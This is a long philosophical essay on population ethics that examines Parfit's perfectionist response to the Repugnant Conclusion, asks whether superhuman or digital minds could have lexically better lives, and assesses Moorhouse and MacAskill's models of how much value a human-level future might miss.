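It is less clear what someone should do if she can bring about either Alpha or Y. Parfit considers two answers. Perhaps she should choose Alpha because it is better, though this would leave a million times *N* people with half the well-being they could have had, for the sake of art and friendships they will never share. Or perhaps she should choose Y, even though it is worse, because it gives the same number of people more well-being and shares it more equally.

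The second answer leads to an odd cycle of choices. If she can choose only between A and Y, Parfit says she should choose A. If she can choose only between A and Alpha, she should presumably choose Alpha, since it is better. So she should choose Y over Alpha, Alpha over A, and A over Y. If all three are available, Parfit says that on this view she should choose A, although he thinks Alpha is better.

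### When the loss is small

A third argument combines the other two. It starts with *N* people at level 100. In the next world, *N* people are at 101 and a million times as many are at 95. In the last world, everyone is at 99. If each world is better than the one before, then a large enough population at 99 is better than the original population at 100. Repeating the argument leads down to Z.

Parfit thinks we must accept that the second world is better than the first. From the second to the third, each of the *N* best-off people loses 2 units and each of the others gains 4, so two million units are gained for every unit lost. Parfit replies that the best things in people's lives would be slightly worse in the third world than in the second, so the two might be only imprecisely equal. He admits that this isn't plausible in itself, but again defends it by saying that the Repugnant Conclusion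 is even less plausible.

This seems to be the weakest part of his view. The loss of all art and friendship is a serious reason to doubt that Y is better than Alpha, but here the best things only get slightly worse. It is hard to see why such a small loss should matter as much as the gains to a million times as many people, unless one gives special importance to the best-off. That would bring the view close to the Elitism he rejected.

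### The best things in painful lives

Perfectionism may not even count against every version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Venkatesh distinguishes two versions. On the first, for any population with excellent lives, there is *some* kind of barely good life such that a large enough population with lives of that kind would be better. On the second, this is true of *every* kind of barely good life. Perfectionism gives us a reason to reject the second version, because drab lives are barely good but don't include the best things in life. This reason may not apply to the first version, because other barely good lives do include them.

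Job, in the Bible, had a wonderful life until God tested him with terrible suffering. If he had suffered for long enough and God hadn't restored his fortunes, his life as a whole would have been barely worth living, but it would still have included all the good things from his earlier years. In a Cinderella life, the misery comes first. Venkatesh credits the Job example to Simon Beard, who also argues that perfectionism can't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

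Venkatesh also imagines people with excellent lives who have a chronic illness but don't feel the pain because their water supply contains painkillers. If someone gradually lowers the dose, the pain can make their lives barely worth living, even though they still have the same friends and listen to the same music. For example, the good things in each life might be worth 100 while the pain takes away 99. A population of these people a thousand times larger than the original would have a thousand times as many friendships and discoveries. Venkatesh thinks it would also have better art, since a thousand people as gifted as Bach could learn from each other. If only the best things mattered, this larger population would be better than the original one.

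The example also undermines Parfit's answer to the Up Down Argument. Suppose everyone in Y has good things worth 200 and pain that takes away 198. Y then has art, science and morally good people, so Parfit can't say that the lack of these things makes Y worse than Alpha.

One might doubt that people could live like this, because pain bad enough to cancel almost all the value of an excellent life would make it hard to write a symphony or be patient with a child. Job's case avoids this problem because his good years were over before his suffering began. One might also say that the value of a life depends on its shape, so we can't simply subtract the bad years from the good ones. Venkatesh replies that he only needs the claim that enough suffering could make any excellent life barely worth living.

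A perfectionist has two better replies. She can accept that a vast population of Cinderellas might be better than a smaller population with excellent lives, and say that she only ever found the drab world repugnant. Or she can say that the suffering in these populations always outweighs the extra art and friendship. Venkatesh grants that the second reply is reasonable, but the perfectionist would then be rejecting the conclusion because suffering is bad, not because of the value of the best things in life.

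### A minute of ecstasy

Fanciullo raises another objection in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*. He imagines a population, Short-Lived Z, in which each person lives for one minute that is as good as any in an excellent life. He argues that imprecision arises only when things differ in quality. Short-Lived Z and a population of people with long, excellent lives differ only in how many people they contain and how long those people live, so we can compare them exactly, and the one with more minutes of excellent life is better. An excellent hundred-year life has about 53 million minutes, so 54 million of the one-minute lives would be better.

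Fanciullo then adds a hundred drab years to each short life and spreads the minute of ecstasy across them. Each person gains something and loses nothing, so this population seems better than Short-Lived Z. Since "better than" is transitive, Parfit's view seems to imply that a vast number of people who live on muzak and potatoes for a century, with one minute of ecstasy each, would be better than the population with excellent lives.

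Parfit's own case, where everyone in Z has one of the best experiences once, is very similar, and he found it less repugnant than the original. Fanciullo doubts that a minute of ecstasy would make much difference to someone who finds the original repugnant. If a defender denies that the drab years are an improvement because they lower the average quality of each life, Fanciullo replies that a small amount of torture might then be a better addition than a great many drab years. He also doesn't think the added years make the comparison imprecise. A banker who gets a pleasant writing job on the side and gives up nothing for it has improved her career, even though writing is very different from banking.

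The claim about one-minute lives is easier to resist. As Venkatesh notes, many of the best things in life take time, such as finishing a project or seeing one's children succeed. Fanciullo suggests thinking of each short life as one minute taken from an excellent life, with all the memories of that life. But those memories would be false. A woman who has existed for forty seconds hasn't brought up a daughter, however vividly she remembers doing so, just as two minds with an engineered past haven't grown up together. If the best things in life include real relationships and achievements, one-minute lives differ from excellent lives in quality as well as length, so we can't compare them exactly. Someone who thinks that only the feeling matters can't give this reply.

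### Great art and great suffering

In 1986, Parfit set aside the problem of great suffering because the populations he was comparing didn't contain any. This is reasonable when testing the Repugnant Conclusion, but a perfectionist who wants to rank possible futures for the real world has to say how suffering compares with the best things in life.

Beard and Kaczmarek quote an unpublished draft in which Parfit discusses ancient Greece. Slavery helped make possible the Greeks' great achievements in drama, philosophy and mathematics. Parfit suggests that the Greeks should have abolished slavery even if this would have prevented most of those achievements. But he also suggests that a history without slavery or those achievements might not have been better than what happened, only imprecisely equal to it.

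If abolishing slavery had meant losing Greek drama, and no gain in well-being could make up for that loss, abolition would have made history worse. Parfit doesn't say this, so Beard and Kaczmarek infer that slavery must be bad in a way comparable to the loss of the best things in life, and not only because it reduces well-being. They think a special concern for relieving suffering may be part of his view, though he never said so clearly.

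Such a concern would also help with Job. If great suffering counts against a world as strongly as the best things count in its favour, a perfectionist can say that a population of Jobs is worse than one with excellent lives. But she might then have to say that someone in chronic pain who is glad to be alive makes the world worse by existing.

Many people will also think that Parfit's verdict on Greece gives suffering too little weight, and that history would have been better without slavery even if we had lost Sophocles and Euclid. A perfectionist can agree if she lets enough suffering outweigh the best things in life. She then has to say how much suffering is enough, and why a large enough amount of ordinary happiness couldn't also outweigh the best things.

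## If better goods than ours are possible, how does perfectionism rank human lives?

Parfit held that enough excellent human lives would be better than any number of lives like a lizard's. If other minds could have lives as far above ours as ours are above a lizard's, the same view might rank enough of those lives above any number of ours. That depends on what makes human lives so much better than a lizard's.

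### Babies who never grow up

In his 2016 paper, Parfit imagines a series of human beings who stop developing at earlier and earlier ages, such as 12, then 11, and so on down to newborn babies, each with the best life they can have. If a large enough gain in numbers could always make up for stopping slightly earlier, a vast number of babies who never develop would be better than many adults living the best lives adults can live. Parfit finds this conclusion repugnant. He finds it just as repugnant to draw a similar conclusion from a series that runs from human beings back through our ancestors to the earliest animals that could feel anything.

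The argument also applies to a single life. If it were always better to live much longer at a slightly lower quality, the best future for any of us would be an extremely long life with only the pleasures of a baby. Someone with no firm opinions about imaginary populations may still be sure she doesn't want such a life.

Parfit's answer relies on imprecise equality. He accepts that the best adult lives aren't lexically better than the best lives of people who stop at 12, that these aren't lexically better than the best lives of people who stop at 11, and so on down to age 1. But "not better than" isn't transitive when comparisons are imprecise, so the best adult lives can still be lexically better than lives that stop in infancy.

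### Continuing the series upwards

Parfit also observes that adults stop developing and change only in other ways. We can imagine beings who keep developing. Within a few more decades, they could follow any argument, in any field, that a human can follow. A few centuries later, they would have abilities and relationships that we have no words for, and human adulthood would seem to them the way infancy seems to us.

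Parfit didn't extend his series in this direction. The following argument does so, and he might have rejected it:

1. Enough of the best adult human lives would be better than any number of lives that stop developing in infancy.
2. This is because adult lives contain great goods that infants can't have, and not because adults are human or because we happen to be adults.
3. There could be minds whose lives contain great goods that we can't have, and that are as far above our goods as ours are above an infant's.
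4. If a gap of this kind makes the higher lives lexically better in one case, it does so in the other.
5. So enough of these superhuman lives would be better than any number of the best human lives.

The lack of a sharp line between human adults and these minds is not a good objection, because there is no sharp line between adults and babies either, and Parfit's appeal to imprecision applies equally to both gaps. A perfectionist who wants to reject the conclusion has to reject the second or third premise, explain why the two gaps differ, or give up the first premise.

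Parfit would probably have had some sympathy with the third premise. In *On What Matters*, Parfit (2017) suggests that future humans, or "supra-humans", may achieve great goods that we can't now imagine, though he doesn't say that these goods would be lexically better than ours. He also thought that some of our successors might create worlds that gave everyone, including the people who had suffered most, a reason to be glad that the universe exists, though this wouldn't justify their suffering. Beard and Kaczmarek discuss the remark about supra-humans alongside his perfectionism, but they ask how bad it would be to lose the best things in life.

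The last claim in Parfit's 2016 paper also makes the extension harder to reject. He says we can believe that it would be worse if, instead of many people with a high quality of life, there were many more people whose lives were *well* worth living but much less good. So on this view, a life can rank below a better kind of life without being drab.

Even on this view, each human life worth living would make the world better, and adding ten billion happy humans to a superhuman world would improve it. We would have to choose between the two kinds of life only if there weren't room for both. One superhuman mind wouldn't necessarily outrank all of humanity, because Parfit's 2016 view requires a sufficient number of the better lives, and he doesn't say how many that is.

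### The best things in whose lives?

Parfit's earlier argument was about losing the "best things in life". If better goods than ours are possible, this phrase might mean the best goods that exist, the best possible goods, or any goods above a fixed standard that human goods already meet.

If "the best things in life" means the best that exist, then Mozart's music is among them while humans are the only advanced minds, and losing it would be a disaster. If superhuman composers then appear in another galaxy, Mozart's music no longer counts as one of the best things, although the music hasn't changed. If still better composers replace them, their music stops counting too, and if there is no best possible good, this could go on forever. This reading also overvalues lesser goods when nothing better exists. In a world of lizards, basking in the sun is the best thing in life, so a perfectionist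 would have to protect it as strongly as we protect Mozart's music. Parfit denied this kind of claim when he said that nobody should refuse people great benefits to save a bad performance of *Boléro*.

If "the best things in life" means the best things that are *possible*, what counts as best doesn't depend on who exists. But human lives may then contain none of these things. Superhuman lives would contain them only if nothing better were possible, and if something better is always possible, no life could contain them. If human lives contain none of the best things, perfectionism gives us no reason to prefer ten billion excellent human lives to a vast population of lizards, since the lizards' lives contain none either. Parfit introduced perfectionism to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but it would no longer do so in the case he cared about.

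This reading has an even worse consequence when combined with an earlier version of the view, which Parfit (1984) called the Lexical View in *Reasons and Persons*. That version has two levels. Lives below the lower level are Mediocre, lives above the higher one are Blissful, and no number of Mediocre lives could have as much value as one Blissful life. Parfit admits that this has an implausible implication. If nearly everyone in the future had a life just below the Mediocre Level, but one person in every ten billion suffered so much that her life wasn't worth living, it would be better if there were no future people at all. This follows, for example, if it takes a Blissful life to make up for a life of such suffering, since no number of Mediocre lives could then do so.

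This may be tolerable if Mediocre lives are very drab. But if the standard is the best that any mind could have, even the best human lives might be Mediocre, and far more than one person in ten billion now suffers so much that their life is not worth living. The human future would then be worse than an empty planet. A perfectionist could avoid this conclusion by saying that human agony is also minor compared with what a superhuman mind could suffer, but that would hardly make the view more attractive.

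The 1984 text fits a fixed standard best. Parfit illustrates the view by saying that no number of pigs' or oysters' lives could be as good as the life of Socrates. He also imagines ten billion people who live as well as the luckiest people alive today, and assumes that they are all above the Blissful Level. So some human lives meet the standard, whatever else is possible. Superhuman lives meet it too, and the view lets a large enough gain in numbers make up for a loss of quality among lives that meet it. If we simply add up the well-being of lives above this level, 101 human lives at 100 are better than one superhuman life at 10,000. A series of goods with no best one isn't a problem either, because each improvement makes lives better by only a finite amount.

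This reading is the most comfortable for humans, which may be a reason to suspect it. If Socrates set the standard just above the pig, and a superhuman philosopher set it just above Socrates, we would need a reason to think Socrates was right. Setting the standard at the level of the luckiest people alive today also leaves unclear how many ordinary lives are high enough.

Parfit's 2016 view compares one kind of life directly with another, so it doesn't need a fixed standard, and the extended argument is strongest here. If the series has no top, enough humans are better than any number of lizards, enough superhuman minds are better than any number of humans, and enough of some further kind are better than any number of those. This is no more contradictory than there being no largest number. But someone with unlimited power to create minds could never choose well enough, because she could always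 have created a lexically better kind.

### Mill's judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill proposed a test for whether one pleasure is better in quality than another. If nearly everyone who knows both pleasures well prefers one of them, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, that pleasure is the better kind. Mill thought it was better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, and that a pig would disagree only because it doesn't know what Socrates' life is like.

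Under Mill's test, only those who have experienced two goods can judge which is better. We might feel certain that no good could be so much better than love and music that no amount of them could match it. But nobody is yet qualified to judge this, because no human has experienced superhuman goods. We are in the same position as Mill's pig, which knows only its own pleasures.

Even our comparisons with lesser lives rest less on experience than Mill's test suggests. Nobody has been a pig, although we know what it is like to enjoy food. Nobody remembers being newborn, so no adult can compare the two states from experience. We rank adult lives above the lives of babies who never develop by seeing what the babies lack. A superhuman mind might be able to see what we lack in the same way, though we can't see it ourselves.

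Such a mind might not be a competent judge. If an engineer built it from scratch, it might never have had a human friendship, and would know only its own kind of life. A person who changed gradually, like the 170-year-old in Bostrom's story, would be better placed because she could remember her human life. But she might no longer be able to enjoy what she remembers. Adults find peekaboo dull, but that tells us very little about how much babies enjoy it. Mill said that people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones. The 170-year-old might likewise undervalue human songs because she has lost the ability to enjoy them.

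The best judge could switch back and forth between a human and a superhuman mind, spending perhaps a year with each. Suppose she did this many times and reported that she wouldn't give up an hour of her superhuman life for any number of human years. This would be good evidence that the hour was much better for her. It would be weaker evidence for "any number", because she could have tried only a finite number of human years, and people are bad at imagining large quantities. She could also be wrong about the comparison if her designers made her prefer her new state whatever it was like.

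Her preference also concerns only her own life. To show that enough superhuman lives are better than any number of human ones, she would need an argument about populations, as Parfit did. Feeling things we can't wouldn't make her an authority on comparing populations, though she might also be much better than us at moral philosophy. If so, we should take her arguments seriously and try to check the parts we could follow.

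Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, is more sceptical. A case for becoming posthuman has to give us reasons we can endorse, which Vaccari argues requires a universal basis for judging what is valuable. Vaccari thinks attempts to provide one fail, and concludes that posthumanity is an unintelligible idea with no moral force. That conclusion seems too strong. A child can reasonably trust adults about the value of things she can't yet understand if she has found them right about other things. A superhuman mind that had earned our trust might similarly give us a reason to change our ranking. But an imaginary judge hasn't earned anyone's trust, and we can give her whatever views we like.

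Parfit objects that we can't test a principle on Nozick's utility monster because we can't imagine such a being. If he is right, and superhuman goods are also unimaginable, the extended argument isn't a fair test of perfectionism. But a perfectionist who says this can't also be confident that nothing ranks above us on her view.

### Are human goods complete in kind?

A perfectionist might instead reply that no great goods are missing from human life, which already has the art, science, deep love and moral goodness that Parfit thought barely good lives would lack. A superhuman mind might understand more than we do and love more people, but it would still be understanding and loving. On this view, superhuman lives would only have more of the goods we already have, while barely good lives would have none of them.

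This reply is most convincing about moral goodness. If a person stays up all night with a dying stranger, for no reward, a better mind could do the same more often but perhaps not better. The reply is less convincing about understanding. A baby who learns that a ball still exists when it rolls behind the sofa has understood something, and we could say that physicists merely understand more. A concept of understanding broad enough to cover both us and superhuman minds may also cover the baby. Love has the same problem, since babies are attached to their parents long before they have friends.

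Parfit says that some of the great differences between the earlier and later parts of our lives involve wholly new features, which implies that others don't, so he isn't claiming that only new kinds of good matter. His musical example is also about degree, since Mozart and muzak are two ends of a fairly smooth range. If enough small differences can make Mozart better than any amount of muzak, then superhuman music could likewise be better than any amount of Mozart, even if it differs from Mozart only in degree.

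The reply works better as a challenge to the third premise. We know what babies lack, so we can say why an adult's life is so much better. Nobody can name a good that is as far above friendship as friendship is above warm milk. Such goods may exist, as Parfit hoped, but a smaller difference might make superhuman lives better than ours without making them lexically better. On his view, lives at 100 may be only imprecisely equal to lives at 95, so a mind slightly better than us in every way wouldn't outrank us.

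### Are our own lives barely worth living?

Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, partly because he thinks we may overestimate how good our own lives are. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö (2020) suggests that an ordinary life, with its ups and downs, might add up to about +1, and that some ordinary lives might fall below zero. In one of his examples, people spend a third of their lives asleep, a third depressed by anxiety, grief or unrequited love, and only a third quite happy. He offers this as a possibility and doesn't try to measure anyone's happiness.

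If Tännsjö is right, the people in the vast population that Parfit found repugnant might be like us. It is the ten billion people with excellent lives whom Tännsjö finds hard to imagine. The Repugnant Conclusion would then mean that enough people like us would be better than ten billion people with lives far above ours. This doesn't seem repugnant to Tännsjö, and someone who agrees with him has a reason to reject the extended argument, which implies that no number of people like us would ever be enough.

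Tännsjö also imagines ten billion blue whales that are never hungry or worried and spend eighty years catching krill in permanent calm. Each whale's life is worth 1,000, while each human life is worth 1. On the total view, more than ten trillion humans would be better than the whales, and Tännsjö doubts that most people would find this repugnant. A perfectionist can agree, because the whales have no art or science. So great happiness alone may not make lives better than any number of ours, but the example is weaker evidence about minds that have both great happiness and greater goods.

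Tännsjö gives a closer example, in which both populations have the higher goods. People in the larger one struggle so hard for them that their lives are barely worth living, while people in the smaller one get them without effort. It would be odd to claim that no number of lives spent struggling for music and friendship could be as good as ten billion lives in which these came easily. So if superhuman lives were better only because they were easier, a perfectionist would have no reason to call them lexically better.

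Tännsjö's low estimate of human lives doesn't by itself support the extended argument either. If humans are at 1 rather than 100, it takes more than 10,000 of them, rather than more than 100, to exceed the total of one superhuman mind at 10,000. This makes superhuman minds more attractive on the total view, but a finite number of humans is still enough to exceed that total. And a perfectionist doesn't rank lives only by how far they are above zero. A perfectionist can rank a widow's life above a lizard's because she has loved someone and no lizard has, even if grief has cancelled out most of the happiness in her life.

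Tännsjö thinks that if higher goods deserve extra weight, they should get it by degree. Suppose an hour of superhuman music counts for as much as 1,000 hours of Mozart, and an hour of Mozart counts for as much as 1,000 hours of muzak. We could then prefer superhuman music in nearly every realistic choice, though 1,001 hours of Mozart would still be better than one hour of it. But 1,001 hours of muzak would also be better than an hour of Mozart, and for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of drab lives would be better. Tännsjö accepts this conclusion, while Parfit thought it was the one thing a theory must not imply.

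For an undecided reader, the extended argument is some evidence for Tännsjö's side. If she finds it incredible that a trillion wonderful human lives could count for less than some group of superhuman ones, and that adding another trillion would never change this, she could reject the first premise. She would then have to accept that enough babies who never develop would be better than many adults. Fanciullo's objections, which don't involve superhuman minds, give her a separate reason to doubt lexical views. But if she finds the claim about babies even less credible, she should keep her perfectionism and accept that humans may not be at the top.

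### A tiny chance of something better

Suppose a government can either cure a disease that is about to blind a million people or pay for research that has a one in a trillion chance of leading to a superhuman world. If superhuman goods are lexically better than human ones, it seems that the government should pay for the research, because no human benefit, however large or certain, outweighs even a tiny chance of superhuman goods.

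Nearly everything anyone does has some minute effect on the chance of a superhuman world. A woman deciding whether to visit her mother or finish a report would have to ask which was more likely to help bring about such a world. Her mother's happiness would matter only if the two chances were exactly equal, which they never are. The argument holds even if superhuman goods are probably impossible, because it requires only a small chance that they are possible.

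One response is to ignore very small chances, such as any risk below one in a million. A person may then take a one in two million risk of losing the best things in life whenever she gains something by it. But if two million people each take this risk separately, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them will lose the best things. Beard and Kaczmarek report that attempts to set such a threshold lead to paradoxes.

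They also discuss a proposal by Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach, which limits the value of the lesser good. Suppose no amount of ordinary well-being can be worth more than 10, while one of the best things in life is worth 20. A 25% risk of losing it then counts as −5, which 6 units of well-being would more than make up for. But if someone takes three separate risks of this size with the same good, the chance of losing it is about 58%. This counts as −11.6, which no amount of well-being can make up for, so the three risks together aren't worth taking even though each one is on its own.

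Parfit couldn't have accepted this solution anyway, because he thought the value of extra lives worth living never diminishes. If human lives were the lesser good, the limit would mean that once there were enough humans, billions more with wonderful lives would add almost no value.

Beard and Kaczmarek therefore suggest using imprecision again. As the chance of getting a superior good falls, the gamble becomes less like having that good and more like having a lesser one. At some point the gamble is only roughly comparable with a guaranteed amount of the lesser good, so choosing the guaranteed amount wouldn't be worse. They adapt a rough scale of Parfit's to show how this might work. At one end, where the two goods are very similar and the chance of the superior one is very low, enough of the lesser good is better than the gamble. At the other end, where the goods are very different or the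 chance is very high, no amount of the lesser good is enough.

This may be a sensible way to compare Mozart with Haydn. But the extended argument concerns goods as far above ours as ours are above a baby's, and the suggested scale puts very different goods at the far end, however low the chance of achieving them. The government would still have to pay for the research. It would also have to consider that the same research might have a one in a trillion chance of producing superhuman agony. If that agony would be lexically worse than any human suffering, the decision would depend on which of two tiny chances was larger or mattered more, and the million people going blind wouldn't affect it.

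## How much value would a future of human-level lives miss?

If minds could have far better lives than ours, a future that goes very well by human standards might still miss most of the achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think this is likely. In *No Easy Eutopia*, they imagine a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. These people can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can live on Earth or beyond it. Bargaining has replaced war, science keeps advancing, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

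To judge how good this is, they compare it with the "best feasible future", which is roughly as good as the top one in 10,000 of the ways things could go. Extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. A guaranteed utopia is worth 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future above 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 a "eutopia", from the Greek for "good" and "place".

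Parfit's later perfectionism doesn't fit on this scale because the scale doesn't allow for imprecise equality. If superhuman lives were lexically better than human ones, any number above 0 would be too high for a human utopia.

MacAskill (2025) explains in *Better Futures* why the fraction matters. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future if it survives would be worth 0.1 on average, where a perfect future is worth 1. Removing every risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making the future perfect if humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, 36 times as much. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, though he is much less sure that anyone knows how to make the future better in this way.

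### Mistakes that nobody would notice

A utopia could miss a great deal of value without anyone in it being unhappy. On the total view, one happy solar system is worth far less than a galaxy full of them, but the people in that one system would have no reason to complain, because extra people elsewhere wouldn't make them better off.

They could also be wrong about well-being. If they fill the future with blissful machines that have no friends and never learn anything, an objective list theorist will think almost everything of value is missing. If they fill it with friendship, art and discovery, a hedonist will think the same resources could have produced far more bliss. Or they might ban the best goods as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. A society that refused to create any minds except human ones could be making this mistake.

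History makes such mistakes more plausible. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with practices such as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims didn't see these as wrong.

### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, so doing badly on one can lose most of the value even if the others go well. Suppose there are five factors, perhaps size, happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, and a future scores 0.5 out of 1 on each. Its value is 0.5⁵, or about 3% of the maximum.

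In the model, a future's value is the product of its scores on several factors. Each score is random and independent of the others, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them is worth 0.48. A future that scores high on most factors can still be worth little because of one low score. For example, with six factors, scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

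If the best possible lives are ten times as good as the best human ones, a future of human lives scores at most 0.1 for well-being. On this model, nothing else about that future can raise its value above 0.1.

Multiplication is clearly right for some factors. The total view, for example, multiplies the number of lives by their average well-being. Multiplication is less convincing for diversity. A world of identical happy people would score 0 for diversity, so multiplying would make the whole world worthless, even though these people enjoy their lives as much as anyone else. If we averaged the five scores instead, a future with 0.5 on each would be worth 0.5.

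The scores may not be independent either. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also get most other things right. If all five scores always rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would reach half the maximum, compared with fewer than 0.1% if they were independent.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few likely futures are mostly great on that view, and "easygoing" if many are. Roughly, a view is fussy if the chance of a mostly great future is less than 1% when people try no harder than they do today to achieve whatever is best.

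The total view is fussy because it sets no limit on value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A mostly great future would have to use most of the available resources in nearly the best way.

Setting a limit on the value of the whole universe changes surprisingly little. The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so ours can add only a tiny amount to the total. A rich woman may value each extra dollar less than a poor woman does, but if you give her two dollars, she values the second almost exactly as much as the first. Similarly, twice as much happiness in our part of the universe would still be almost twice as good.

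A limit on value matters only if it applies to what *humanity* adds and is low enough for us to get near it. (Number-dampened views have a similar limit on how much extra lives can add.) Suppose that *x* star systems full of good lives are worth *x*/(*x* + 1). A common-sense utopia that fills one star system is then worth 0.5, and no future can be worth more than 1. Star systems full of suffering count the same way, but negatively. We can apply the formula to the good and the bad separately and add the results, or subtract the bad from the good before applying it. There are about 10²² stars within reach.

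| Future | Total view | Limit, good and bad separate | Limit, bad subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every star system good | 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Every star system good except one, which is bad | almost 1 | just under 0.5 | almost 1 |
| A million good galaxies, a million equally bad ones, and one common-sense utopia | 10⁻²² | almost 0 | 0.5 |

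If we treat good and bad separately, one bad star system among 10²² is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. That is like spending four millionths of a cent of the world's $400 trillion in wealth on something bad. The essay's figure is less than a ten-millionth of a cent, which is probably a slip for a ten-millionth of a dollar. The view is even fussier if there is no limit on how bad suffering can be.

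If we subtract the bad first, the view is easygoing, but it has the strange result in the last row. Two million galaxies, half of them full of misery, are together worth nothing, but adding one happy star system makes this future as good as the common-sense utopia alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill also object that if there is no limit on how bad things can get, such a view may favour human extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

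They conclude that the correct view probably isn't easygoing. But the total view also has strange results, such as implying that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds this harder to believe than the result in the last row of the table can reasonably keep an easygoing view.

Someone unsure which view is right could average the values that the views assign. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, the utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unlimited view and 0.8 on each of two limited ones. With equal confidence in all three, its average value is about 0.53, so it barely counts as mostly great. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible ways of comparing views make this gap larger on the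 unlimited view, in which case the utopia is worth a smaller fraction of the best feasible future.

### What would a ceiling near the human level change?

Suppose the best possible minds would have a well-being of 1,000 and use the same resources as humans, who have 100. On the total view, a human civilisation that filled every star system would achieve 10% of the possible value. If no mind could exceed 100, that civilisation would achieve all of the possible value. A ceiling at the human level therefore matters a lot if humans spread across the universe, but hardly matters if they stay in one star system, because it would raise their share only from 10⁻²³ to 10⁻²².

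A ceiling on well-being also doesn't limit how efficiently a mind can reach it. If a digital mind could reach 100 with a tenth of the resources a human needs, the human civilisation would again have 10% of the possible value.

On the average view, if there is nobody else in the universe, how much value a future of human-level lives would miss depends almost entirely on the ceiling. With a ceiling at 100, a single solar system of people near that level would be close to the best possible future, since numbers don't matter. The ceiling makes almost no difference on the easygoing view in the table, because numbers can make up for quality. If human lives were only a tenth as good as the best, ten star systems of humans would be worth as much as one system of the best minds, and there are plenty of star systems. A perfectionist who thinks numbers can't make up for the gap between us and superhuman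 minds needs a ceiling to avoid concluding that even a universe full of happy humans would lack something more important than everything it had.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the ceiling is probably high, partly because the best experiences seem far better than most others. They quote Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy and said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt. If we take him literally, five seconds of this bliss would be about sixty million times as good as five ordinary seconds. They doubt he would have made the trade. He also had a human brain, so his bliss does more to suggest that most human lives fall far short of what humans can feel than to suggest that other minds could feel more.

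They also argue that human-level lives could miss most of the expected value even if better minds are probably impossible. If we are 90% sure that no mind could go above 100, but think there is a 10% chance that some could reach 100,000, the expected well-being of the best mind is 10,090. A human at 100 has about 1% of that. This is a good reason to find out whether there is a ceiling, but it would still be 90% likely that human lives are already as good as lives can be.

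### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 to forecast how digital minds might develop, giving probabilities and reasons. Eighteen studied digital minds, eighteen worked on AI research or policy, and seven were professional forecasters. Another twenty were mostly philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and four claimed no specific expertise. The survey counted a computer system as a digital mind only if it could have experiences and had at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

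The median respondent thought there was a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that someone would create one by 2050. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups and professional networks and warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They recommend also looking at a survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, which had a larger and more representative sample of AI researchers. The median date in that survey for a 50% chance of AI systems with experiences was also 2050.

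For several questions, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median estimates suggested that digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one's creation. But most respondents doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity would contribute much to the total within ten years, though some thought they could be important.

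The forecasts are weak evidence for a ceiling on how good a life can be. A respondent might think minds with better lives than ours are possible but expect companies to have little reason to build them so soon, or might expect most of the welfare to come from a vast number of smaller minds. If the forecasts are right, early growth in digital welfare will come mainly from the number of digital minds rather than from lives better than ours.

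### Futures that are worse than nothing

In the product model, each score is between 0 and 1, so no future can be worth less than zero. But a future full of suffering could be much worse than that. Suppose 5% of futures have a value of −1, as bad as the best ones are good, and the other 95% average 0.03. The average over all futures is then about −0.02, so survival would be bad in expectation.

The model has to subtract suffering separately, as one version of the limited view does. Letting scores be negative doesn't fix the problem, because if a future scored −0.5 on two factors, multiplying them would give +0.25, a positive value for a future that is bad on both.

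Moorhouse has since said that they left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely. MacAskill would give suffering perhaps four to ten times as much weight as happiness, but he expects missed opportunities to be more common than suffering created deliberately or by accident. Such forecasts about what people will do are uncertain. When Caviola and Saad's survey asked whether the welfare of digital minds would be good or bad overall after ten years, the answers leaned slightly towards good, but about 20% of those who answered expected it to be bad.

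### Is the best feasible future the right standard?

Calling a happy world 0.001% as good as it could be makes it sound barren. Moorhouse raised this worry in April 2026, when *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett 2026) invited readers of an online forum to question him. He answered that the joy and discovery in such a world would be real, and could far exceed everything humanity has enjoyed so far. Similarly, someone with ten million dollars is rich, even though she has only 0.005% as much as someone with $200 billion.

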